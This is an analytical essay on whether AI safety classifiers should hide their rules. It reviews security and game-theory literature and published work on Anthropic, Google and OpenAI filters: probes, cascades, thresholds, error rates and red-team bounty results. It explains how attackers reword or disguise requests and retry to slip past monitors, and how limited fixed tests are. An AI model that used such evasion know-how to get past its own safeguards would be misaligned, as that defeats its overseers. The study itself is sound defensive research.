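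A key with one wrong digit also fails as completely as a random one, so a failed guess doesn't show how close it was. A classifier, however, tends to give similar texts similar scores, so when one request scores just above the threshold, a similar one may score just below it. Honest users run into this threshold too, which hardly ever happens with a key. A nurse with a question about overdoses cares a great deal where the threshold is, while a bank customer with the right password has no reason to care how the bank checks it.

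The principle therefore doesn't oblige a provider to publish its weights, but it does give designers a useful test, which is how well the filter would work if attackers knew the rule. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, similarly says that obscurity works in many cases but that vendors should not rely on it as their main protection. Sometimes there is no good alternative to obscurity. As the Princeton post points out, the military can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the route. A filter is more like the ship than the cipher, although the verification programmes for security professionals are closer to a key, because they rely on a credential that the provider can check and revoke.

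### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to the US government, tries to explain in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) why programmers distrust secrecy and soldiers depend on it. He gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder but is much less likely to catch a second who saw the first one fall. He argues that secrecy works best when attackers face the defence for the first time, learn little from an attack and can't pass on what they learn.

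Computer systems often meet none of the three conditions. Swire notes that the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month, and that a successful hacker could tell the world with almost no effort. A public chatbot is in a similar position, because a failed attempt may take only a few seconds and users can share whatever works. But Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script and get stuck when a step fails. Secrecy may therefore stop many casual attackers even if it doesn't stop skilled ones.

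Disclosure can also help defenders, for example by alerting them to a flaw or showing them how to fix it. Swire's later article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, combines the two effects in a matrix:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

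Different details of the same filter can fall into different cells. The list of subjects it covers belongs in the public-domain cell, since anybody can discover it with a few questions. Error rates fit the open-source cell, because an attacker gains little from learning that a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, while customers could use the figure to choose a provider or press for improvements. Publishing the weights and threshold would help attackers more. It would also help outside researchers find faults, but only the provider could fix those faults, which is an argument for showing the weights and threshold to selected testers rather than to everybody.

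Swire treats surveillance as an exception to his doubts about secrecy in computer security. An intruder who falls into a pit discovers it, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing. A refusal is like the pit, while OpenAI's offline detection, which examines conversations afterwards, is more like the camera. The security benefit of offline detection comes from hiding the decision, so a provider could get it even if it published the rule.

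On the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security specialist Dave Aitel told Swire that analogies between physical and computer security were worthless and that Swire had not proved his central principle. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises the paper but points out that its "semi-mathematical" model ranks quantities only as high or low. The missing numbers matter a lot for a filter, because an attacker might need three tries or three million.

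A company may also keep information secret for reasons other than security. In a follow-up article, Swire separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition, and Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes the two assessments as largely independent. A provider might hide its training data mainly to stop rivals from copying an expensive classifier. That may be a good commercial reason, but it isn't evidence that the secrecy makes the filter harder to get round.

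### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied a more precise version of the problem, in which people change what a classifier sees in order to get the result they want. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game between a "Jury", which designs the classifier, and a "Contestant", who responds to it. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. A person with features x can present features u instead, at a cost c(x, u), and chooses u to maximise

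f(u) − c(x, u).

A person gains 2 by being accepted rather than rejected, so a rejected person will change their features if they can get accepted for less than that. The Jury wants its decision to match what the person deserved before the change. Its error is the share of people for whom the two differ.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 650, and applicants find it worthwhile to inflate their scores by up to 50 points. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 650, people with true scores as low as 600 will get loans. If it publishes 700, only people with true scores of at least 650 can reach the cut-off, so the bank makes no mistakes. But qualified applicants with true scores between 650 and 700 now have to inflate them to get a loan. A filter's safety margin puts a similar burden on harmless users, who may have to reword a question to get it answered.

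Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is a number for the destination minus a number for the starting point. They also show that without such a restriction, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that unless a widely held assumption about computation is false, no method can always find even a rule that is the best among similar rules in reasonable time.

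The theory shows that a published rule can work if its designer allows for gaming in advance, but the designer needs a good estimate of how much effort gaming takes. A bank may know roughly how far people can improve a credit score in a year, but a chatbot provider has much less idea how far a skilled writer can disguise a request.

### When people have to guess the rule

Hardt and colleagues also warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn about them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, took up that warning. In their model the Jury hides its rule f, and people estimate it from a sample of other people's results. They then respond to their estimate, f̂, while the Jury goes on assuming that they respond to f. The "price of opacity" is the resulting increase in the Jury's error:

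price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

The first term is the error when people respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is the error when they know it. A positive price means that secrecy hurts the party keeping the rule secret.

Even a tiny error in applicants' estimate of the cut-off can defeat the bank's plan. Suppose the invented bank hides its cut-off of 700 and applicants believe it is 699. Because people raise their scores only as far as they think they need to, everybody with a true score from 650 to 699 presents exactly 699. The bank then rejects them all, although it wanted to lend to every one of them. If they had believed the cut-off was 701, an equally small error, almost all of them would have succeeded.

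Ghalme and colleagues prove a condition under which secrecy must hurt the Jury. Let E be the set of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. For some of them, secrecy turns a correct decision into a mistake, and for the rest it turns a mistake into a correct decision. The second group can't be larger than the Jury's total error under the published rule, since each of its members was one of those errors. It follows that

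price of opacity ≥ P(E) − 2 × err(f, f),

where P(E) is the share of the population in E. If that share is more than twice the error of the published rule, secrecy makes the Jury's decisions worse.

The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending platform, using simulated applicants who learned the rule from samples. Secrecy raised the error by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. Roughly half of the deserving applicants with little information were wrongly rejected, though they could have succeeded under a published rule. One simulated applicant would have got her loan if she had left her details alone, but she changed her application because nearly all her contacts had been turned down, and the lender rejected her.

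These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. In this model, everyone in E would be accepted under the published rule and rejected under the hidden one, and secrecy never lets through anyone the same published rule would have stopped. Secrecy hurts the bank by turning away good customers, and the calculation counts each one as equal to a bad loan. A provider worried about biological weapons would give a harmful answer far more weight than a mistaken refusal, so the same secrecy could be worth having. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases with a negative price of opacity, in which secrecy reduced the total error.

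Another difference, which favours attackers, is that the simulated applicants respond only once, while a chatbot user can usually try again. In the bank example, a person who falls one point short would probably get the loan on a second application.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure the effect of publishing a rule by dividing the designer's cost under a published rule by its cost under a hidden one. They assume that people can act strategically only if the rule is published. Ghalme and colleagues instead assume that people can learn about a hidden rule and game their estimate of it. Much of the disagreement over secrecy depends on which assumption is closer to the truth. It is hard to defend the assumption that users learn nothing about a chatbot's hidden rules when anyone can question it all day.

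Whether secrecy helps also depends on what the opponent wants. According to *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), hiding which rule was picked at random helps against an opponent who only wants the classifier to make mistakes, but transparency can serve the designer better when people want a favourable decision for themselves.

### When publication changes what people do

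A published rule may also encourage people to acquire the quality that the classifier is meant to detect. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a firm that wants to hire productive workers at a fixed wage. The firm can't observe talent, so it relies on two features. A causal feature, such as useful training, makes workers more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. A correlational feature tends to accompany talent, but anyone can fake it with almost no effort.

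When the firm hides its rule, applicants know about the causal feature but can't identify the correlational one. Talented applicants already stand out on the correlational feature, so they train only as much as they need to. When the firm publishes the rule, less talented applicants fake the correlational feature until it is no longer informative, and talented applicants have to train more.

If training costs talented people much less than others, only they train enough, and the firm can pick them out. If the difference is small, both groups train and the firm hires both, but it can still gain if training raises productivity enough. Wang and colleagues find that publication can be most attractive to the firm when the correlational feature is a strong predictor, which is also when a firm would be most tempted to hide it. But workers have to pay for the extra training, and they prefer secrecy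 in most cases where the firm prefers publication.

For a safety filter, the argument works only if publication makes requests safer. A list of suspicious words is a correlational feature, because an attacker who reads it can avoid the words and still want the same dangerous answer. Proof of permission to test a client's network is closer to a causal feature, because getting it changes whether the work is legitimate. Dropping the dangerous part of a question is too. Under the model, providers therefore have good reason to explain what would make a request acceptable, but little reason to publish the words or scores that trigger a block.

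### The legal dispute over gaming

Legal scholars have debated the same problem in credit scoring, policing and tax. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as a change in behaviour that affects an algorithm's estimate without changing the "key characteristic" it is meant to measure. For a lender, that characteristic is the borrower's ability to repay. People can game an algorithm by avoiding it, altering its inputs or feeding it misleading data. Designers can respond by disclosing less, but they can also collect more data, use a more complex model, change it quickly or rely on features that people can't easily alter.

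Bambauer and Zarsky argue that gaming usually makes decisions less accurate and wastes effort on both sides, but also gives people some control over how others judge them. Gaming and the measures against it affect groups unequally, because some people are less able or willing to game a system. A hidden filter rule could also affect users unequally if a practised user knows how to reword a refused question and a newcomer gives up.

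Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think that institutions cite gaming far too readily. The US tax authority, for instance, hides the formula that helps it select returns for audit and the scores the formula produces, arguing that any disclosure would help evaders. In a 2019 draft of the article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, they credit Bambauer and Zarsky with one of the few serious analyses of gaming, but criticize them for not examining closely when disclosure leads to it.

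Cofone and Strandburg ask how closely a feature tracks what the decision maker cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision. They conclude that harmful gaming is possible only in a narrow range of cases. People can rarely falsify the data behind a decision, so they would have to change their behaviour. A complex model makes it hard to know which change would help.

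Their argument is weaker for a chatbot's input check, because the user writes the text being checked and can change it with a few keystrokes, and the wording may reveal little about the user's purpose. Output screening is harder to get round because an attacker has to hide the harmful content from the filter and still be able to use it. Whether rewording is harmful also depends on who does it. For example, a pharmacist who rephrases a wrongly blocked question is correcting the filter's mistake.

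Cofone and Strandburg's other main point, that disclosure can be partial, applies well to filters. A provider with a good reason to hide its threshold still needs a separate reason to hide its error rates or that it blocked a request. Decision makers also choose how easy their systems are to game. A company may find secrecy cheaper than a better classifier, even when society would gain more from the classifier.

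### A worked example

An invented example shows what a hidden threshold can achieve. A filter gives one harmful request a score of 0.8. An attacker can disguise the request to lower its score, but each reduction of 0.1 subtracts 1 from the attacker's payoff, which could represent time, skill or a less useful answer. Success adds 3. Some harmless requests score between 0.5 and 0.7.

If the provider publishes a threshold of 0.7, an attacker has to disguise a request so that it scores just below 0.7. The disguise costs slightly more than 1 and the gain is 3, so the filter stops no attackers. With a published threshold of 0.5, the disguise costs slightly more than the gain of 3. The lower threshold therefore deters every attacker in the example, but it also blocks all the harmless requests that score from 0.5 to 0.7.

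Now suppose the provider hides the threshold, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. A disguise that gets past both still costs too much. One that gets past only 0.7 works half the time, so its expected profit is about

½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

The attacker will therefore try it. The hidden threshold stops half of these first attempts but also blocks the harmless requests in the band half the time. It is a compromise between the two published thresholds.

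The result changes if the attacker can try again. If the provider redraws the threshold at each try, the chance of at least one success in three tries is

1 − (½)³ = 87.5%.

| Threshold | Attackers who succeed | Harmless requests from 0.5 to 0.7 that the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 0.7 | all | none |
| Published, 0.5 | none | all |
| Hidden, one try | 50% | half |
| Hidden and redrawn, three tries | 87.5% | half at each try |

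Swire recommends unpredictable changes because they make old knowledge useless. They do so here, since the attacker can't use a refusal to predict the next draw, but each new draw also gives the attacker another chance to get through. If the provider kept one hidden threshold instead, an attacker who had to spend resources on a new disguise each time would learn from a refusal that the threshold was 0.5 and give up. Half of all attackers would still get through, and they could keep using what worked.

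The penalty for failure can matter more than secrecy. If an attacker lost more than 1 on each blocked attempt, in addition to the effort of the disguise, even the first try would not be worth making. The hidden threshold would then deter every attacker while still letting through half of the harmless requests in the band. Charges for refused requests and account suspensions can serve as this penalty, but they also affect harmless users whom the filter flags by mistake. Secrecy helps most where attackers get few tries or lose a lot on each one.

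The attacker in this example knows both possible thresholds and the odds. Only the result of the draw is secret. The provider could publish the whole design without weakening the filter, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The result of the draw serves as the key, but it is a very small key because it has only two possible values.

### What one decision can reveal

Information theory limits how much an attacker can learn from each attempt. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A visible decision to allow or block a request therefore reveals at most one bit about the hidden rule, and a hundred decisions reveal at most a hundred bits. If the attacker is already 99% sure that a request will be blocked, the decision reveals only about 0.08 bits on average.

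More detailed notices can reveal more about the rule. If each refusal names one of five categories, there are six possible results, including an answer, so each result can reveal up to about 2.6 bits. A score with two decimal places could reveal up to 6.7 bits. This is a sound reason to withhold scores from people who might attack the filter. The case against naming a category is much weaker, because the subject of a blocked request is usually obvious to the person who wrote it.

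One bit is tiny compared with the billions of numbers in a modern classifier, but an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the classifier, because one request that gets through may be enough. *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* describes a similar objection by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, that an attacker who would need a very large number of questions to determine a secret for certain may still have a significant chance of guessing it in one or a few attempts. The one-bit limit therefore can't show that a filter is safe. Only red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat the filter, can measure how many tries it withstands.

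A hidden decision can reveal less than one bit of information, because the attacker may not know whether the filter acted. Anthropic has defended an invisible safeguard with a version of this argument, saying that people can probe visible ones. The protection is weaker when attackers can check the answer, for instance by running the code it contains. Hiding the decision also denies harmless users the chance to rephrase the question or appeal.

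## Laboratory tests: how the classifiers are built and how well they sort requests

A provider can keep its filter's threshold secret and still explain how it built the filter. Anthropic and Google have both published technical papers on their classifiers, with formulas, computing costs and error rates. The filters' accuracy depends heavily on their training examples and on how much of the conversation they process. Most recent progress has been in lowering computing costs enough to run the filters on every message.

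### From a written list to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced Anthropic's basic method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that defeat a safeguard on most or all of the requests it should stop. They reasoned that one lucky answer would be of little use to an untrained person who wanted to make a chemical weapon, because that person would need correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

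The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows high-school chemistry, household cleaning products and the chemistry of baking. The allowed list also includes requests about crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, so that this classifier learns to leave them to other safeguards.

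Anthropic then uses a version of Claude that wasn't trained to refuse to write example requests in every category on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. In a step called augmentation, software translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifier doesn't depend on one style of writing. A further model invents new attacks. To limit false positives, Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

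Because nobody has to write and label the examples by hand, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating new data. But machine-written requests may not resemble what real users ask.

Anthropic then fine-tunes (trains further) two language models on the examples. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and gives one verdict. The output classifier has a harder job, because users see the answer while the main model is still writing it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. It can stop the answer at any point but cannot take back what the user has already read. The training therefore shifts gradually from the score at the current token, s_t, to the highest score so far:

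p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t).

The number ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start would make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would contribute to training. In a test on 10,000 answers to attack prompts, the output classifier stopped 117 of them too late to prevent harm.

The last step is to choose a threshold for each classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. The limit was 5% on single requests from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On longer WildChat conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the main model's own refusal rate.

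The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have ruined the product. A later version, trained on the chemical weapons list, blocked more than 95% of the attack prompts in an automated test, while the main model alone blocked 14%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, though the latter figure rests on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The refusal rate also depends on the subjects covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, which also included biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

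### Reading the answer together with the question

The 2025 design used one classifier to check the prompt and another that checked the answer without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this division left gaps, because some requests were recognisable as harmful only once the main model had begun to respond, and some answers only when read with the request. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much" could refer to flour or to poison, depending on the request.

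Disguising an exchange gives the attacker less accurate answers, because the main model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Under two disguises that had got past the old filters, it answered 49% and 32.3% correctly. The large gap between those two scores is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

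The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer every few tokens as it is generated, taking the whole conversation into account. Anthropic didn't need to train a new model for this, because the existing input classifier worked well. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the old pair of classifiers. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation, mainly because a larger model now had to read every answer.

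### What a second stage costs

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share p of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

C = c₁ + p × c₂.

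In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap model cost about a third as much as the expensive one, and about 10% of traffic went on. If the expensive model costs 1 unit, the average is

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The cascade therefore uses less than half as much compute as running the better classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more, Anthropic had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, because even perfect screening would have removed only the remaining 23%.

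Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage, since a flag only triggers a second look. False negatives matter much more, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the better classifier. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

### The probe

The newest system uses a probe as its first stage. As the main model processes each token, it computes a large set of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

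z_t = w · a_t + b.

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The raw score z_t, known as a logit, can be any number, and the function

σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%.

The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

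A single odd token can produce a high score by accident. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits of the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16.

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. That one token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average logit is about −3.4, which corresponds to only 3%. In service, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the server then has to store only one number.

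The probe is also hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the score of that paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic instead weights each token's training error in proportion to e^(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the token's average logit. A token with an average logit of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. Rating the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the total error, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot.

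When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the result is −0.25, or about 44%. Whether the system blocks that exchange depends on a final threshold, which Anthropic has not published.

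The combination works well because the two stages tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and a text classifier differed more in which exchanges they rated most suspicious than two text classifiers did, and together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

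### The 40-fold saving and the 0.05% refusal rate

The main results for the new system are a 40-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.05%, but both depend on what it is compared with. The table shows how much computation each of Anthropic's systems uses relative to Anthropic's own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|
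| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in computation, from 150 to 3.5, is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of the reduction comes from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which cut computation to about a third without any contribution from probes or cascades.

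The compute formula explains most of the final step. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eightfold reduction, as is the reported fall from 27.8 to 3.5.

The refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the filter ran on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting them. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe flagged about 5,500 for the second stage, and the system would have refused about 50. The second stage therefore cleared roughly 99% of the flagged exchanges.

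Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the older figure is for added refusals in a small sample, under a different list of forbidden subjects. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the improvement is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. Anthropic's last step mostly lowered cost and improved resistance to attack.

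A refusal rate also isn't a false positive rate, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the 50 refusals were probably false positives, but the experiment did not measure how many.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google tested probes on a harder subject. They tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which look much like the everyday questions of programmers and security staff. They ran the probes on the user's prompts but not on the model's answers.

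Prompts to Gemini can be up to a million tokens long, and a harmful request may take up only one sentence. A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from that sentence, and it missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. A probe that used the highest score of any token caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because each extra token is another chance for an accidental high score.

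The design that Google selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

score = max over t of (α_(t−9) v_(t−9) + … + α_t v_t) ÷ (α_(t−9) + … + α_t).

Here v is a token's score and α is a learned weight for how much that token matters. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although Google had trained it only on short prompts. An older design trained on long prompts had similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much to train.

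The next table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Google prompted to act as a classifier. Recall is the share of attacks a filter catches.

| Test prompts | Measure | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | false positives | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | false positives | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | false positives | 1.2% | 0.7% |
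| Short attacks | recall | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Long attacks | recall | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | recall | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | recall | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Attacks reworded by another model | recall | 57.5% | 79.4% |

The probe does remarkably well for a classifier that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google's combined error for it is only 2.64%, because the formula for choosing thresholds and comparing classifiers gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting is sensible for a public chatbot, where nearly everyone is harmless, but it means that a probe can miss more than 40% of one kind of attack and still get an excellent overall score.

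Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's in having two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to the language model. The cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

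### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages, as its 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent (a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer) explain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether the conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more computing power examines it only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get round the safeguards.

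A topic filter has a simpler task, because whether a question is about biology is usually much clearer than whether the person asking means harm. But it sends every biology question to the second stage, including students' homework. If 3% of a service's traffic were about biology, the second stage would have to check at least that 3%.

### The filter for cyberattacks on Fable 5

Fable 5's two-stage cybersecurity filter follows the pattern of Constitutional Classifiers++, but its training data differs. Anthropic started with forbidden exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works alone, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form.

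Anthropic tested the filter on ExploitBench, which covers 41 browser bugs. It ran the test for each bug five times under each of two sets of conditions, making 410 episodes of up to 300 turns. The filter flagged 407 of the episodes, after 27 turns on average.

The high rate is impressive, but the filter had many chances to flag each episode. A filter with only a 5% chance of flagging any one turn would still flag about 75% of episodes within 27 turns and nearly all of them within 300. The result is therefore good evidence of how the filter handles long projects but only weak evidence of how it handles single questions. The main model had also done some work by turn 27, when the average flag arrived, and the flag could not undo that work. Anthropic considers Fable 5 no more useful for cyberattacks than the older Opus 4.8, which takes over after a flag. That seems reasonable for a complete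 attack, since most of the 300 turns would remain after the flag.

The episodes were also undisguised. The model was openly trying to exploit a browser, and nobody was trying to hide this from the filter.

### Which parts are public

The papers disclose far more about the design of the filters than about the rule that settles a case.

| Filter | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Sample list for chemical weapons, training formula, limits on false positives | Trained classifiers, some details withheld for security |
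| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Formulas, 16-token average, 0.55 and 0.45 mix, share of traffic passed on | Probe weights, training examples, both thresholds in service |
| Fable 5's cyber filter | Two-stage design, outline of the training data | Examples, thresholds, how the two verdicts combine |
| Google's probes | Designs, formulas, error rates by type of prompt | Trained probes and thresholds in service |
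| OpenAI's monitors | Two-stage design, topic of the first stage | Trained classifiers and thresholds |

This division fits the principle of open design fairly well. Other researchers can check the formulas and improve on them, and Google's team tested one of Anthropic's earlier probe designs against its own. An attacker who knows that the probe contributes 55% of the final score still can't calculate that score without the weights and the activations.

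Anthropic also shows how a provider can reveal a filter's strictness without revealing its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues state that they set several of their test classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Readers learn how often these classifiers would interrupt ordinary users, but not the logit value that triggers a refusal. Customers could compare two providers' refusal rates if both measured them on the same conversations.

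Khatri and colleagues go further and argue that probes give the defender an advantage that is hard to counter, because an outside attacker cannot see the activations. With a closed model on a server, the attacker indeed cannot see them, but can still change them by rewording the request and can tell from a refusal or an answer whether the change helped. Hiding the activations therefore slows the attacker's search but doesn't prevent it.

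### Why a good score on a fixed test is not enough

Fixed test sets, whose prompts were written before the test began, have two features that make filters look better than they are.

The first is the mix of prompts. Khatri and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on three public collections:

| Collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.7% | 98.5% |
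| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls when harmful prompts are rare. If half the prompts in the first collection were harmful, those figures would imply a false positive rate of about 0.3%. On the invented service with 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, the same probe would catch 98 or 99 of the harmful exchanges but raise about 30,000 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 99.7% to about 0.3%.

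The second feature, that the prompts in a fixed set do not react to the filter, matters more for the argument about secrecy. Khatri and colleagues used only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak, not the adversarial ones, and left resistance to attack for later work. Anthropic's 7,000 exchanges do contain real attacks, but people wrote them to defeat other systems. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some results from 2025 call for the same caution, because the red-teamers had not aimed at the improved classifiers.

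The test set can also influence the design. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers using the same attacks they then used to score the pair. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, so the effect on that pair was probably small. But developers who repeatedly make choices this way will end up with a filter tuned to the test. The team warns that relying only on synthetic tests can have this result and recommends regular red-teaming by people.

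A person who adapts can exploit whatever a filter misses. Imagine a filter that stops 99% of the attacks in a test. Someone who tries 100 different attacks, each with an independent 1% chance, has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one success. Afterwards that person has no reason to go back to the 99% that fail. The test measures the average attack, while the attacker keeps the best one. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may need fewer than 100.

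In Google's tests, the selected probe caught 97.6% of attacks that used known jailbreaks but only 57.5% of those that another model had reworded. Even the reworded prompts were fixed in advance, not adjusted in response to the probe's verdicts. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Fixed tests are still the best way to compare costs, find weak spots such as long prompts, and check that an update hasn't broken anything. They can't show whether hiding a filter's rules helps, because the prompts would get the same scores even if the provider published every weight and threshold. Measuring the effect of secrecy requires attackers who can use what they know about a filter, and ideally a comparison between those who know its rules and those who don't.

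## Adversarial tests: how long the filters hold against people trying to defeat them

Large groups of outsiders have spent weeks attacking Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, though in one public contest a participant found one within seven days. Specialists with inside knowledge have bypassed several versions of the filters. The results are hard to compare because the attackers differed in skill, information, number of attempts and time available.

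### The 2025 bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic's first large test of Constitutional Classifiers was a two-month bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and estimate that 183 actively took part. They told participants how the system was built and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the top prize of $15,000, a participant had to use a single approach to get the model to answer all ten, each in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants who submitted answers learned which ones had passed and could resubmit once.

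Nobody succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions. One report seemed to answer all ten, but only because a server fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. The choice of questions also mattered, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest.

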